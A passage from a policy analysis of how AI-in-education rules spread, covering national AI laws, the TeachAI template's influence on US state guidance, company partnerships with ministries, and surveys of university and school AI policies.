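South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, five months after the country's legislators demoted its AI textbooks. Its list of "high-impact" AI includes the evaluation of pupils up to secondary school, so it would cover the essay grader, but the education entry does not mention university students, admissions or cheating detection. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, covered decisions about enrolment and educational opportunity, alongside housing and insurance, in a list that looks more like American anti-discrimination law than the EU's annex. Colorado's legislators also postponed their law. The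 bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 comes closest to the EU's annex, covering access to education and the evaluation and monitoring of students. Japan's 2025 AI law does not list risky uses.

Four texts are a small sample, so I would not read much into the differences between them. They suggest that the general idea of singling out high-stakes decisions about learners has appeared well beyond Europe, whether or not it originated there. Outside Brazil, there is little sign that legislators worked from the EU's list.

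Companies also seem less likely to apply EU rules worldwide to school software than to privacy. The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so a Californian company with customers in Portugal will have to comply. A social network may prefer to run one set of privacy controls worldwide, but companies already adapt school software to each country's language, curriculum and exams. Adding the EU's safeguards only to the European version would cost them comparatively little.

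### Does soft law lead to hard law or replace it?

Defenders of soft law see it as a first step. Governments can agree on principles long before they can agree on penalties, and by the time they legislate they have a common vocabulary. The AI Act is good evidence for this. Its main requirements come from the 2019 guidelines, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD definition revised in November 2023.

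Critics think ethical principles let everyone put off the law. Munn, whom Kaliisa and colleagues cite, calls AI ethics principles "meaningless, isolated and toothless" and argues that they let companies carry on without lawsuits or fines while legislation catches up. The United States fits this description. Its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights warned against continuous surveillance in education, but the federal government abandoned that approach in 2025 without having made it law.

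The EU might have passed the AI Act even without the guidelines, since Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became Commission president. The guidelines probably influenced the content of the law more than the decision to legislate. UNESCO's guidance could influence national laws in the same way, but only in countries whose legislators already want to act.

AI literacy became a legal duty in 2025 and a softer one in 2026. The amending regulation describes literacy as a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions" and suggests that governments draw on the Commission and OECD's voluntary framework for schools. Four months later, EU ministers approved conclusions on the need for citizens of all ages to be able to engage critically with AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). Such conclusions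 are political statements. Soft law has thus partly replaced a binding rule, much as Munn would predict.

The Council of Europe's work is harder to classify. Finishing the literacy recommendation before the legal instrument fits the view that soft law comes first, but it also lets governments cite the recommendation if the instrument never arrives. The Council's experts are still drafting the instrument, which is some evidence against the critics.

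The high-risk duties are due to begin in December 2027, more than eight years after the experts published their guidelines. Legislators could postpone the date again, and a second delay would be much better evidence for Munn's view than the first, because they will have had 16 more months to get the standards ready.

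## Other sources that ministries copy from

Officials who must publish AI guidance quickly can draw on sources other than UNESCO, such as templates from nonprofits, guidelines from neighbouring governments and workshops run by companies. The best evidence on which sources they choose comes from the United States, where the states are mainly responsible for schools and most have written AI guidance since 2023.

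### What American officials cite

Memon and colleagues studied the guidance of 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico, which totals 1,539 pages and ranges from two pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois. They searched each document for links and for the names of organisations and laws, and found 328 distinct sources. Counting a source once for each state that cites it gives 898 state-source pairs.

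| Type of source | Distinct sources | State-source pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups, nonprofits and unions | 102 | 224 | 25% |
| Laws | 11 | 128 | 14% |
| Research institutes and universities | 78 | 127 | 14% |
| Federal government | 32 | 121 | 13% |
| Professional associations | 16 | 64 | 7% |
| Other states | 18 | 61 | 7% |
| Companies and consultancies | 15 | 58 | 6% |
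| International organisations | 16 | 58 | 6% |
| Media, reference works and others | 38 | 52 | 6% |
| Foundations | 2 | 5 | 1% |

International organisations and companies each account for 58 pairs, but the figure for international organisations is too high because it includes foreign governments' websites. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, appears in 28 of the 36 documents, more than any other source except FERPA, the US federal law on pupils' records, which appears in 29. No framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight.

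The figures are better evidence of which sources are visible than of which are influential. They also come from a rich country, and Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger found that African governments cite policy sources from abroad much more. A ministry in Malawi might well rely on UNESCO much more than Ohio does.

The states' lists of sources have little in common. Their average Jaccard similarity, the share of two states' combined sources that both cite, is 0.13. The median state cites 19 sources, and two such states would reach that score by sharing only four or five. Sharing FERPA, the children's online privacy law, the US Department of Education and TeachAI would nearly be enough. Lists from states in the same region are no more similar than lists from different regions.

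Officials also cite their counterparts elsewhere. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations from one state to another. In 53 of them, officials only pointed readers to the other state's work, and in the other eight they reused some of its material. North Carolina and Ohio, for example, built on Washington state's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which a person starts the task and reviews what the software produces. North Dakota then used North Carolina's plan for introducing AI.

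Most of the borrowing is from a few states that published early. Oregon published in August 2023, and Washington and North Carolina followed in January 2024. Publishing early did not guarantee being copied, since only four states cite California, which published in September 2023. Washington's document has "human-centered" in its title, so later states that use the phrase may have taken it from Washington rather than from international guidance. A single author decided which citations counted as borrowing, and the paper discloses that its first author helped write Washington's guidance. Neither point would change the overall picture much.

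### The same topics almost everywhere

The states agree more on topics than on sources. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in all but one of the documents (97%), and equal access to AI appears in 86%. But only 42% discuss rural or underserved districts, and five documents (14%) discuss tribal communities.

Memon and colleagues then tested whether a state's circumstances predict what its officials write about. They compared states by population, school spending, broadband access, poverty and party control, and only one of the 16 comparisons they report showed a clear difference. In the five states whose officials discuss tribal communities, the median share of Native pupils is 10.3%, compared with 0.4% in the other states. Alaska has the largest Native share of any state, but its officials did not discuss tribal communities.

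Oddly, states whose officials discuss rural schools tend to be less rural than the rest (a median rural population of 16.6%, against 28.1%), although a gap of that size could easily be chance. The tests covered only 36 documents, so they could have missed moderate effects, and they compared only whether a topic appeared, not how fully officials discussed it.

Federal law probably explains the agreement on privacy, as Memon and colleagues suggest, since it gave every state the same rules to cite. But the laws that states cite most widely concern pupils' privacy and disabilities, so they don't explain why nearly every state covers bias, though a shared template might. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance* covers privacy, academic integrity and bias, and doesn't mention rural or tribal pupils. This is weak evidence of copying at best, because an official who had read a few newspaper articles about ChatGPT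 could have written much the same list.

### Where TeachAI came from

Five organisations announced TeachAI on 2 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools and is now called CodeAI; the testing company ETS; the International Society for Technology in Education; the online teaching site Khan Academy; and the World Economic Forum. In *Education and Tech Leaders Come Together to Offer Guidance on Integrating AI* (TeachAI, 2023), the founders promised practical help for governments and said they would bring in Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI. Khan Academy was already piloting an AI tutor and ETS was developing AI products, so some of the founders had a commercial or institutional interest in schools using AI.

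Code.org staffs and operates TeachAI, according to the initiative's *Steering Committee* page. The advisory committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the two largest American teachers' unions, UNICEF and the World Bank, but not UNESCO or the OECD. The participating government agencies include 33 of the 35 state education departments whose guidance Memon and colleagues studied, as well as ministries from Chile, Cambodia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Many officials who cite TeachAI therefore work for a department that takes part in it.

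TeachAI published its toolkit in October 2023 and revised it in May 2025. Much of its appeal is practical, because it includes a sample guideline, sample letters to parents and staff, and notes on what to adapt. Some of the sample guideline's rules are quite specific, such as those prohibiting teachers from using AI detectors to catch cheating and schools from using AI to monitor teachers in the classroom.

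Wyoming's officials used the template word for word, and those in West Virginia and Utah adapted it. TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) warns users that its examples are "not meant to be copied verbatim". Across all the documents, Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. The phrases overlap, so one copied 30-word sentence counts 21 times. A more cautious count, of sentences with almost exactly the same meaning, came to 88.

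Guidance copied closely from another source may also include that source's commitments. TeachAI's sample ends with a promise to review the guidance every year. In Memon and colleagues' coding, Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah all commit to regular reviews, but fewer than half of the 36 documents do.

Memon and colleagues call the reliance on such groups "soft" outsourcing and suggest that state departments lack the time and expertise to do the work themselves. That is plausible for Wyoming, which has the smallest population of any state. Their tests don't show it, because they measured school spending per pupil, not how many people in each department work on AI.

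### Does TeachAI pass on UNESCO's ideas?

TeachAI's sample guideline contains little evidence that its text came from UNESCO. Its four footnotes cite ChatGPT (for the explanation of generative AI), a Californian research centre, the US Department of Education and an association for academic integrity. TeachAI credits the department for the idea of keeping "humans in the loop", so Wyoming's human oversight clause probably did not come from UNESCO. If TeachAI had taken its text from UNESCO, UNESCO would have influenced Wyoming indirectly, and the 58 pairs would badly understate its influence.

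The rest of the toolkit draws slightly more on UNESCO. A passage on ethics quotes UNESCO's 2023 guidance, which was consulted two weeks after it came out. The toolkit also recommends the European Commission's ethical guidelines for teachers. TeachAI's *Resources for Policy and Guidance on AI in Education* lists UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and an OECD paper as further reading. Wayne Holmes of University College London, who co-wrote UNESCO's 2023 guidance, is one of TeachAI's individual advisers. So some indirect influence is likely, but it would be easier to find in the choice of themes than in the wording.

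UNESCO and TeachAI differ on age limits. UNESCO asked governments to set a minimum age, while TeachAI's 2023 principles described what ChatGPT's terms required. The 2025 edition adds that schools shouldn't rely on vendors' defaults alone, but it still proposes no age. TeachAI also calls broad bans on AI "a futile effort", arguing that pupils with their own devices would keep using it. Norway's government has since taken the opposite view for younger pupils.

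Influence also runs from TeachAI to the international organisations. In the 2023 edition, TeachAI promised its own AI literacy framework for summer 2024. By May 2025, its AI literacy page was devoted to the framework that the OECD and the European Commission were writing with Code.org's support. TeachAI's planned framework seems to have become this one. *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* (Couture, Martini and Robertson, 2025) questions the plan to test fifteen-year-olds' AI literacy in 2029 and also draws attention to Code.org's part in the framework. Code.org is an American nonprofit, so a ministry that distrusts such organisations does not avoid their influence by choosing the OECD's text.

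TeachAI also collects and redistributes government guidance. For its *Guidance for AI in Education*, reviewers studied state guidance issued up to January 2025, along with guidance from nine countries and regions and six nonprofits, and turned the common themes into checklists for future drafters. Some of those states had worked from TeachAI's template, so the reviewers were partly finding TeachAI's own ideas. Drafters may mistake the checklists for evidence of independent agreement.

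TeachAI includes education organisations as well as technology companies. eSchool News' *Big Deals* (2024) reports that associations of state education chiefs and school boards helped to lead the work on TeachAI's policy proposals, as did a Southeast Asian ministers' organisation and the National Education Association (NEA), a teachers' union that bargains with school employers. NEA's *AI Education Partner Resources* recommends the toolkit to the union's members and suggests using it to inform state and national guidance.

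### Federal policy and the departure from UNESCO

The US Department of Education is as widely cited as TeachAI, but the office that produced its 2023 report on AI and teaching lost its staff in the March 2025 cuts. A month later President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young Americans. It made AI literacy a national aim and directed a White House task force to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits to produce teaching materials. In July the department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI. None of these measures requires states to write guidance.

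The order fits the tone of the state documents, 86% of which mention AI's effect on jobs or the need to prepare pupils for work. But it didn't create that tone, since seven of the eight documents last updated in 2024, before the order, already discuss work. Officials in Democratic and Republican states also cover much the same topics.

Adams, Rodgers and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns*, reached a somewhat different conclusion after comparing California, Texas, Florida and New York with federal policy between January 2023 and January 2026. They found both convergence and divergence, and linked the differences to political support, institutional capacity and policy priorities. Besides guidance, they examined legislation and executive orders, where party politics is more likely to show. Of their four states, only California is among the 35 that Memon and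 colleagues studied. Four large states are too few to show whether politics matters in general, but the findings are a reason not to conclude from guidance alone that it doesn't.

On 22 July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO for the third time. It remains a member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*. ACA's *United States to leave UNESCO by end of 2026* reports that the government objected to UNESCO's support for "divisive social and cultural causes" and for the UN's development goals, and to its admission of Palestine in 2011. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said she deeply regretted the decision, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

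The American withdrawal from UNESCO will probably have little effect on the country's school guidance. State officials rarely cite international organisations, and they can still download UNESCO's documents. The United States had also left UNESCO before the vote on the 2021 Recommendation and rejoined only in 2023, so it never approved the text. Brookings argues that the country will lose its part in international discussions of education. UNESCO, in turn, will negotiate norms for AI in schools without the government of the country where many of the products come from. American nonprofits and companies can still advise other countries' ministries.

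### Companies that advise governments

Google ran AI Policy & Guidance Labs in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Spain and Sweden. *From policy to practice* (Chase and O'Donnell, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explains that the labs brought education policy experts together with leaders from schools and universities. Participants left with formal position statements and 12-month plans for carrying them out. Google wants to turn this pilot into an "out-of-the-box" model for education systems worldwide.

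Chase and O'Donnell, who both work on education at Google, say that outside experts helped to design the sessions and that the resulting plans would suit any company's AI product. That may well be true, but a plan can favour a supplier without naming it. A 12-month timetable for introducing AI assumes that schools should introduce it, and participants who had spent the sessions drafting one would find it awkward to go home and propose what Norway did. Google doesn't say how many participants were ministry officials or whether any government has adopted a plan. Researchers could look for evidence of influence if they were able to compare the position statements with later national texts.

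Some governments have gone further and signed agreements to put a company's chatbot in their schools. OpenAI and the Estonian government announced one in February 2025, starting with pupils in the 10th and 11th grades that September. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils within two years. El Salvador has also completed a readiness assessment with UNESCO, which produced a report with recommendations rather than a product. Once pupils across a country use one chatbot, officials writing a guideline have little reason to include a rule that the chatbot would break.

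UNESCO's demand that an official body validate tools before schools use them would matter most when a ministry has already announced a partnership. Validation by that ministry would be hard to trust, so the body would have to be independent of it.

### The argument over partnership

In September 2026, Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, published *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds*, a sharp criticism of the international frameworks by Susan Robertson and Michele Martini, academics at Cambridge and Naples. They ask whether the frameworks protect learners or mainly encourage more use of AI and so provide companies with more data. They criticise UNESCO's two competency frameworks and the joint framework from the OECD and the European Commission, so they see the public bodies as part of the problem rather than an alternative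 to the companies.

In *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, Robertson and Martini used software to map how terms are connected in the documents. They found that pupils appear as partners who constantly exchange information with AI systems, while teachers mostly monitor them. They think the OECD and European text goes furthest, making schools places where companies can test systems and extract data.

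This method can show how drafters describe teachers, but not what teachers do. A list of what pupils should know will naturally focus more on pupils. The charge that teachers are marginal also seems harsh on UNESCO, which wrote a framework of 15 competencies for them. The argument about data is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from people who favour partnership. EdTech Hub's *How might we create policies and programmes that enable use of AI* cites UNICEF's finding that the rules generally let children's data flow from public schools to companies, but rarely require companies to share what they collect with public authorities or researchers.

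Supporters of partnership point to what ministries lack. Chase and O'Donnell say that many education leaders have no clear policy to work from and need time with colleagues who face the same problems. EdTech Hub, which receives British foreign ministry funding for its work on AI, thinks governments need companies' help to benefit from AI, but on the governments' own terms and under strong public oversight. It suggests that ministries check products against benchmarks made for education and try new tools under supervision before settling the rules. Kenya's communications regulator has run such a trial scheme, and the first participant built a small server to deliver lesson materials offline.

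Google and its critics use nearly the same words about teachers. Chase and O'Donnell wrote in May 2026 that teachers "are not mere monitors" of pupils' AI use and should decide when to use it. In November, The New York Times reported that Google would turn off search for schools that wanted to block AI entirely. Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) reports that American unions said the decision undermined democratic decision-making in education. If the reports are right, a school can still decide how its teachers use Google's AI, but it would lose Google search if it blocked AI entirely.

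The unions are divided about working with companies. David Edwards of Education International is one of TeachAI's individual advisers, and the National Education Association promotes its toolkit. They may reasonably think they can have more influence by taking part. Teachers' unions have had less success with the states, since Memon and colleagues found no union credited with writing any state's guidance.

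EdTech Hub's condition for partnership, strong public oversight, is the hardest to meet. Mauritius requires educational technology companies to register, declare how they process data and assess the risks of handling pupils' information, which are stricter requirements than many richer countries have. But UNICEF's research suggests that very few countries have the staff and money to check whether companies comply. The ministries least able to check often have the most to gain from a company's free workshop.

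## What universities, schools and teachers do with the guidance

Universities in most countries write their own rules on teaching and exams, so advice from UNESCO or the OECD can reach them without passing through a ministry. Schools have less freedom and usually wait for direction from a ministry, a district or a head teacher. In both cases, teachers and lecturers are the last to interpret the guidance, and surveys suggest that many of them have received very little of it.

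UNESCO surveyed at least 450 schools and universities in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI, the GCED Clearinghouse reports. In 2025, 19% of higher education institutions in another UNESCO survey had a formal AI policy, according to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. The two samples can't be compared directly, so the share may not have doubled.

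UNESCO's 2023 survey covered both schools and universities, and universities were ahead, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023). If 15% of the universities in that sample already had something in writing, a rise to 19% by 2025 would be modest. But the 2023 survey counted formal guidance as well as policies, while the 19% covers formal policies only, so a comparable figure for 2025 would probably be higher. The two figures therefore don't show how quickly universities have been adopting guidance or policies.

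Neither sample was random. In 2023 UNESCO polled its own networks of associated schools and University Chairs (academic posts and teams that carry its name). The 19% probably comes from a similar group, since UNESCO addressed its questionnaire on AI in higher education to the chair holders and the coordinators of its university networks. If so, the figure describes universities that already work with UNESCO, based on answers from academics who may not know what their legal office has approved. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of institutions in these networks had guidance on AI or were developing it. Both numbers may come from the same universities, in which case the headline figure depends on whether guidance still in development is counted.

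The older figure, from May 2023, is also out of date, but UN DESA's *International Day of Education 2025 dedicated to AI* still presented it as current.

Researchers have found similar gaps on university websites. For *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) looked for one leading university with public guidelines on generative AI in each of several European countries. They had to check 27 universities and discarded 17 that had no guidelines, including all six they tried in France. They weren't trying to measure how common guidelines are, so 10 out of 27 shouldn't be read as a rate. A survey of 217 European universities, described in Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026), found that a quarter did not know whether their doctoral students were using AI, and that few were preparing guidelines on it.

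### What leading universities say and what they build

*How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education* (Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure what universities have done. Between January and May 2026, Chan went through the websites of the top 100 universities in the Times Higher Education ranking and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it has an AI task force, a senior person in charge of AI, a degree in AI, a policy for students or a compulsory AI course. Chan gave three points for a compulsory course or a leadership post, two for a degree programme or a university-wide policy, and one for a student club or a series of events. A university's score is the share of available points it earned, from 0 to 1.

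| Region | Universities | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (without Canada) | 37 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Oceania | 6 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Canada | 2 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Europe | 35 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Asia | 20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Most universities score between about 0.45 and 0.65. A few score above 0.80, and the ones Chan names (Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, Illinois, Purdue and Texas at Austin) are all American. No African or Latin American university is in the sample, because none is in the top 100.

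A university's score has almost no link with its place in the ranking (the correlation is 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Chan concludes that prestige doesn't drive adoption, but this goes further than the data allow. Every university in the sample is among the most prestigious in the world, so comparing them reveals little about how they differ from less prestigious ones. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xiao and colleagues looked at the top 500 universities in another ranking, where reputation did seem to influence whether a university had a policy on generative AI. Fewer than a third had a formal policy at the time.

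Chan's second finding is that universities' language about AI goes further than the structures they have set up. Their websites often mention innovation and global leadership in AI, and all 100 universities have an AI task force, but only 12 have a senior executive responsible for AI and about 5% require undergraduates to take an introductory AI course. About 93% use AI in campus services, such as chatbots that answer questions about housing or registration, yet none has a policy requiring AI tools to be accessible to disabled students. Chan acknowledges that general disability policies may include such rules.

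The gap is believable, and scholars of decoupling would expect it, but its size is a matter of judgement because Chan scored the structures and judged the language only by reading it. The index is also rough. Chan acknowledges that it has not been tested for reliability, and four of its 20 questions don't distinguish between universities because every university got the same answer. One of the four is about offering a master's degree in AI. All 100 universities are recorded as offering one, which is odd because the sample includes some specialist institutions in fields such as medicine. Another is about having a "community of practice", which Chan defines, apparently by mistake, as a senior leadership role.

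Chan read only pages in English, which matters most for China. Chan describes universities such as Tsinghua and Peking as having AI schools and degrees but little visible policy. Their policies could be in Chinese. However, Li and colleagues searched in Chinese and also found few policies.

The index's scoring is the harder problem for anyone interested in international guidance. A university gains the most points by appointing an AI executive and making AI courses compulsory. None of the 20 questions covers whether a person checks the decisions that software makes about students, which would matter much more to UNESCO. A university that debated a compulsory course and decided its students should spend the time on other subjects would score lower than one that copied another university's compulsory course without thinking about it.

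### Who decides in the United States, Japan and China

Li and colleagues asked who gets to make the decisions, which is a more useful question for this purpose. They collected university-wide guidelines on generative AI published up to November 2024 by leading universities in three countries. They chose the universities from national lists rather than global rankings, which favour Western institutions.

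| | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities examined | 31 | 37 | 42 |
| Universities with guidelines | 31 | 27 | 6 |
| Guidelines found | 80 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of those with guidelines that let instructors decide | About 70% | 50–60% | Under 20% |

None of the universities banned generative AI. Most US universities left the choice to course instructors, and nearly all offered training, software or teaching materials. Japanese universities wrote broader guidelines with fewer practical examples, and focused on data security and copyright.

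Li and colleagues describe the Chinese approach as centralised, with government setting the direction. That fits what is known of Chinese education, but the evidence here is very limited. Only six of the 42 universities had guidelines, so "under 20%" means one university at most. The other 36 may have been waiting for instructions, or they may have been letting lecturers decide for themselves, which would be the opposite of central control. The search is also two years old. Zhejiang University, one of the six, warned that students who rely heavily on AI may end up learning in isolation while their teachers' role shrinks, a concern American universities rarely mentioned.

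The researchers also recorded which authorities the guidelines cited. American universities relied on recent research and on one another, and made little use of governments or global organisations, a pattern similar to that among American state education departments. In Japan, 26% of the guidelines referred to government policy, chiefly the education ministry's. Chinese universities drew on government and research. Sichuan University's rules on AI in thesis writing cite international standards alongside Chinese ones, but on the whole the universities don't appear to draw on UNESCO's advice directly. It might still reach Japanese universities through the education ministry, whose 2023 notice to them also stresses ethics and human-centred use.

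### How ethics becomes academic integrity

Latin American governments have taken up UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics with some enthusiasm, so the region's universities are a good place to look for UNESCO's influence. *Institutional Guidelines on AI in Latin American Higher Education* (Sánchez-Torres, Chaparro-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for guidelines in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, carried out in April and May 2025. The search found 22, a number the paper describes as strikingly small. The documents cover about 85 institutions, but 65 of those belong to a single Brazilian consortium that issued one text. Fifteen of the 22 come from private universities and five from public ones.

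All 22 guidelines deal with academic integrity (21 in another part of the paper, where a few counts differ by one). Those on teaching all call for students or staff to disclose their use of AI, and almost all call for a person to check what it produces. Fifteen guidelines recommend new assessment criteria, but few supply a rubric or a sample task. Eight set up a committee or other body to oversee AI use, and five mention AI's environmental impact. The researchers note that the documents seldom contain deadlines, indicators or any means of monitoring.

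For comparison, *Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined public guidance from 13 polytechnics and 14 research universities in Canada, where institutions are much richer, as it stood on 1 October 2026. It distinguished bare mentions of a subject from "substantive" guidance, which had to include an instruction, a procedure, a worked example or at least two specific sentences. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, did the coding under the researchers' direction. When it coded a sample a second time, 88% of the codes matched, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that it was accurate.

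| Subject | Latin American guidelines that raise it (of 22) | Canadian institutions that raise it (of 27) | Canadian institutions with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic integrity | 22 | 27 | 21 |
| Disclosing the use of AI | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| Bias (in Canada, bias or accuracy) | 19 | 26 | 20 |
| Privacy | 15 | 24 | 20 |
| Environmental impact | 5 | 14 | 2 |

Nearly all of these texts still address bias and privacy, and in Canada the guidance on privacy is as full as the guidance on cheating, perhaps because privacy law already applied. UNESCO's 2021 requirements for systems that monitor or assess learners place the duty on the institution, to protect the student. Campus guidelines instead place duties mostly on the student, who must not cheat, must disclose AI use and must check the output for bias, and on the lecturer, who must say what is allowed. Only eight of the 22 Latin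 American documents contain recommendations for administrative staff, the people most likely to buy software that sorts applicants or flags students at risk of dropping out. In the terms used for national policies, this shift of duty towards students and lecturers is reinterpretation, because the texts keep the word "ethics" but apply it to different people's conduct.

Part of the shift may come from how the researchers chose their documents. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out administrative guidance, and the Latin American team looked for texts on teaching and research. A university may have careful rules on admissions software in a document that neither team would have collected. Still, these researchers read the guidelines that students and lecturers see.

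The simplest explanation for the shift is that universities already have definitions, panels, penalties and appeals for academic misconduct. All 27 Canadian institutions connect misuse of AI to an existing integrity policy, which Acharya would recognise as grafting. Adding a sentence about ChatGPT to such a policy is quick, but universities have no equivalent committee to handle reports that a chatbot gives worse advice to students who write in a second language. They would have to create one, staff it and give it the authority to overrule people.

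Cheating was also the more urgent problem. Universities need employers to trust their degrees, and within weeks of ChatGPT's release lecturers were reading essays they suspected AI had written. Harm from bias or lost privacy is slower and harder to see, and it affects individual students more than the university's reputation.

Treating AI use as a question of cheating leads almost automatically to instructor discretion, because someone has to decide what counts as cheating on each assignment, and in most universities that has always been the lecturer. Deciding centrally for every course would also conflict with academic freedom, which Li and colleagues think explains much of the American pattern.

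Instructor discretion can mean different things in practice, however. At 12 of the 27 Canadian institutions, students may not use generative AI unless the instructor permits it. At another 13, the instructor decides and there is no default. If a lecturer never mentions AI, as must often happen, a student at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia would break the rules by using it, while a student at McGill, where the guidance states that nobody should assume a default, would have to ask. Most surveys would record both institutions as leaving the decision to instructors.

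### What reaches teachers in schools

Schoolteachers have less support than lecturers, at least in the United States, where the surveys are best. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation, only about half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI, and 6% of teachers say those policies are clear.

The 6% figure can be read in more than one way. The summary at the front of Stanford HAI's education chapter refers to clear policies, but the chapter later reports that teachers said only 6% of their schools had "clear, comprehensive policies". That is a higher bar, since a short, clear rule about homework wouldn't meet it. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, takes the figure to describe only teachers whose schools have a policy. If it describes all teachers, and half of them work in schools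 without a policy, then about 12% of those whose schools have one find it clear. The share is low on any reading, but a ministry that quotes it should know which one it is using.

Students rate their schools' policies more favorably, with 36% calling them extremely clear. Yet 47% have wanted to use AI for schoolwork and not known whether they were allowed to. The second figure is more worrying, because it is hard to say that students have broken a rule if they can't tell what it is.

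A better-documented survey by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation questioned 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had received formal guidance from their school's administrators, meaning a written policy or official advice, on using AI for any of ten tasks such as planning lessons and grading. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among colleagues, and 34% had none.

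Grading is the task where human oversight matters most, but it is also one of the tasks that guidance covers least. About 58% of American teachers had no guidance on using AI to grade work or give feedback. Among those who had some, 54% described it as neither encouraging nor discouraging, which is about 23% of all teachers. Roughly four in five teachers therefore decide for themselves whether to use AI for grading. About 4% have been discouraged from it.

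Stanford HAI counted 30 American states that had issued guidance on AI in education by January 2026, just before Gallup's survey. The contrast with Gallup's results is a clear case of decoupling, although Gallup asked about guidance from school administrators, so a teacher who had read the state's document at home but heard nothing at work would count as having had none. Money seems to matter too, since teachers in richer schools are somewhat more likely to receive guidance, and schools with policies, especially policies that allow AI, tend to be in wealthier and more urban places.

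Even school districts that write AI policies tend to leave the decision to teachers. In a set of American district and school policies described in EdSurge's *Study*, 44.3% allow pupils to use AI only when the teacher says so. Kwantlen has the same rule, but here it applies to people who teach several classes a day and may have had no training in AI.

The comparable evidence from other countries is mostly about universities, and less precise. Welsh school inspectors reported findings similar to the American ones, but without percentages. UNESCO's 2023 survey covered schools in many countries, but only those in its network. The *Higher Education AI Readiness Report* by IREX, an American non-profit organisation, found a gap in policy and governance based on answers from university staff, most of them in Africa and the Middle East. It warns that these answers are personal impressions, not the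 official position of their institutions. In a set of slides, Yamaguchi describes a persistent "governance lag", citing research by UNESCO and the United Nations University on 200 institutions in 19 Latin American countries. The slides also cite a 2026 survey of more than 27,000 students in 35 countries, of whom only 29% thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them on AI.

Some of the highest rates of student use are in countries with little guidance. Constantin lists the share of university students using generative AI in 2025 as 95% in Indonesia, 83% in Kenya and 79% in Brazil, compared with 67% in both Britain and the United States. These rankings are uncertain, however. According to Media and Learning, the OECD puts use among British undergraduates at 95% in the 2025–26 academic year. The two British figures are from about the same time, so the 28-point gap probably reflects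 who was surveyed and what they were asked more than any real change in use.

### Does guidance change what anyone does?

None of the studies described here tests whether the guidance changes practice. Chan, Li and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, and Sánchez-Torres and colleagues all analysed documents. Sánchez-Torres and colleagues state that they did not assess effects on teaching, research or learning, and list this as future work. Gallup asked teachers what guidance they had received, which does not show whether they followed it.

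Gallup found that 69% of teachers with formal guidance on using AI to make materials say the guidance encourages them to do it, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. These figures describe what the guidelines contain rather than their effect on teachers. Even if teachers with formal policies were found to use AI more, the policy might not be the reason, since a head teacher who is enthusiastic about AI is likely both to write a policy and to buy the software.

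Earlier research found that six in ten American teachers use AI for work, and three in ten do so at least weekly, but only 18% have formal guidance on it. Students adopted it even faster. This suggests that guidance isn't what led teachers and students to start using AI, but it could still affect which tasks they use it for, whether they admit to using it, and whether they check its output.

Properly testing whether these rules change behaviour would not be very hard. A university moving from "the instructor decides" to "prohibited unless permitted" could introduce the new default a term early in a random half of its departments, then survey students in both halves about their AI use, anonymously because they have good reason to lie under their own names. Schools that mark with software could count how often teachers change the suggested mark before and after a rule requires them to check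 it. If teachers accepted 98% of marks both before and after, the rule would have added little more than signatures, unless the software was already nearly always right. Norway's restrictions for younger pupils, in force since August 2026, allow a rougher before-and-after comparison, though they don't govern what pupils do at home.

Guidance could also be useful without changing how much anyone uses AI. A written rule protects a teacher who refuses to let software grade an essay, or a student accused of breaking a rule that did not exist. Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) reports a strong correlation between unclear expectations and burnout among surveyed teachers, though the expectations concern the job in general, of which AI is a small part.

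### Judgement or abandonment

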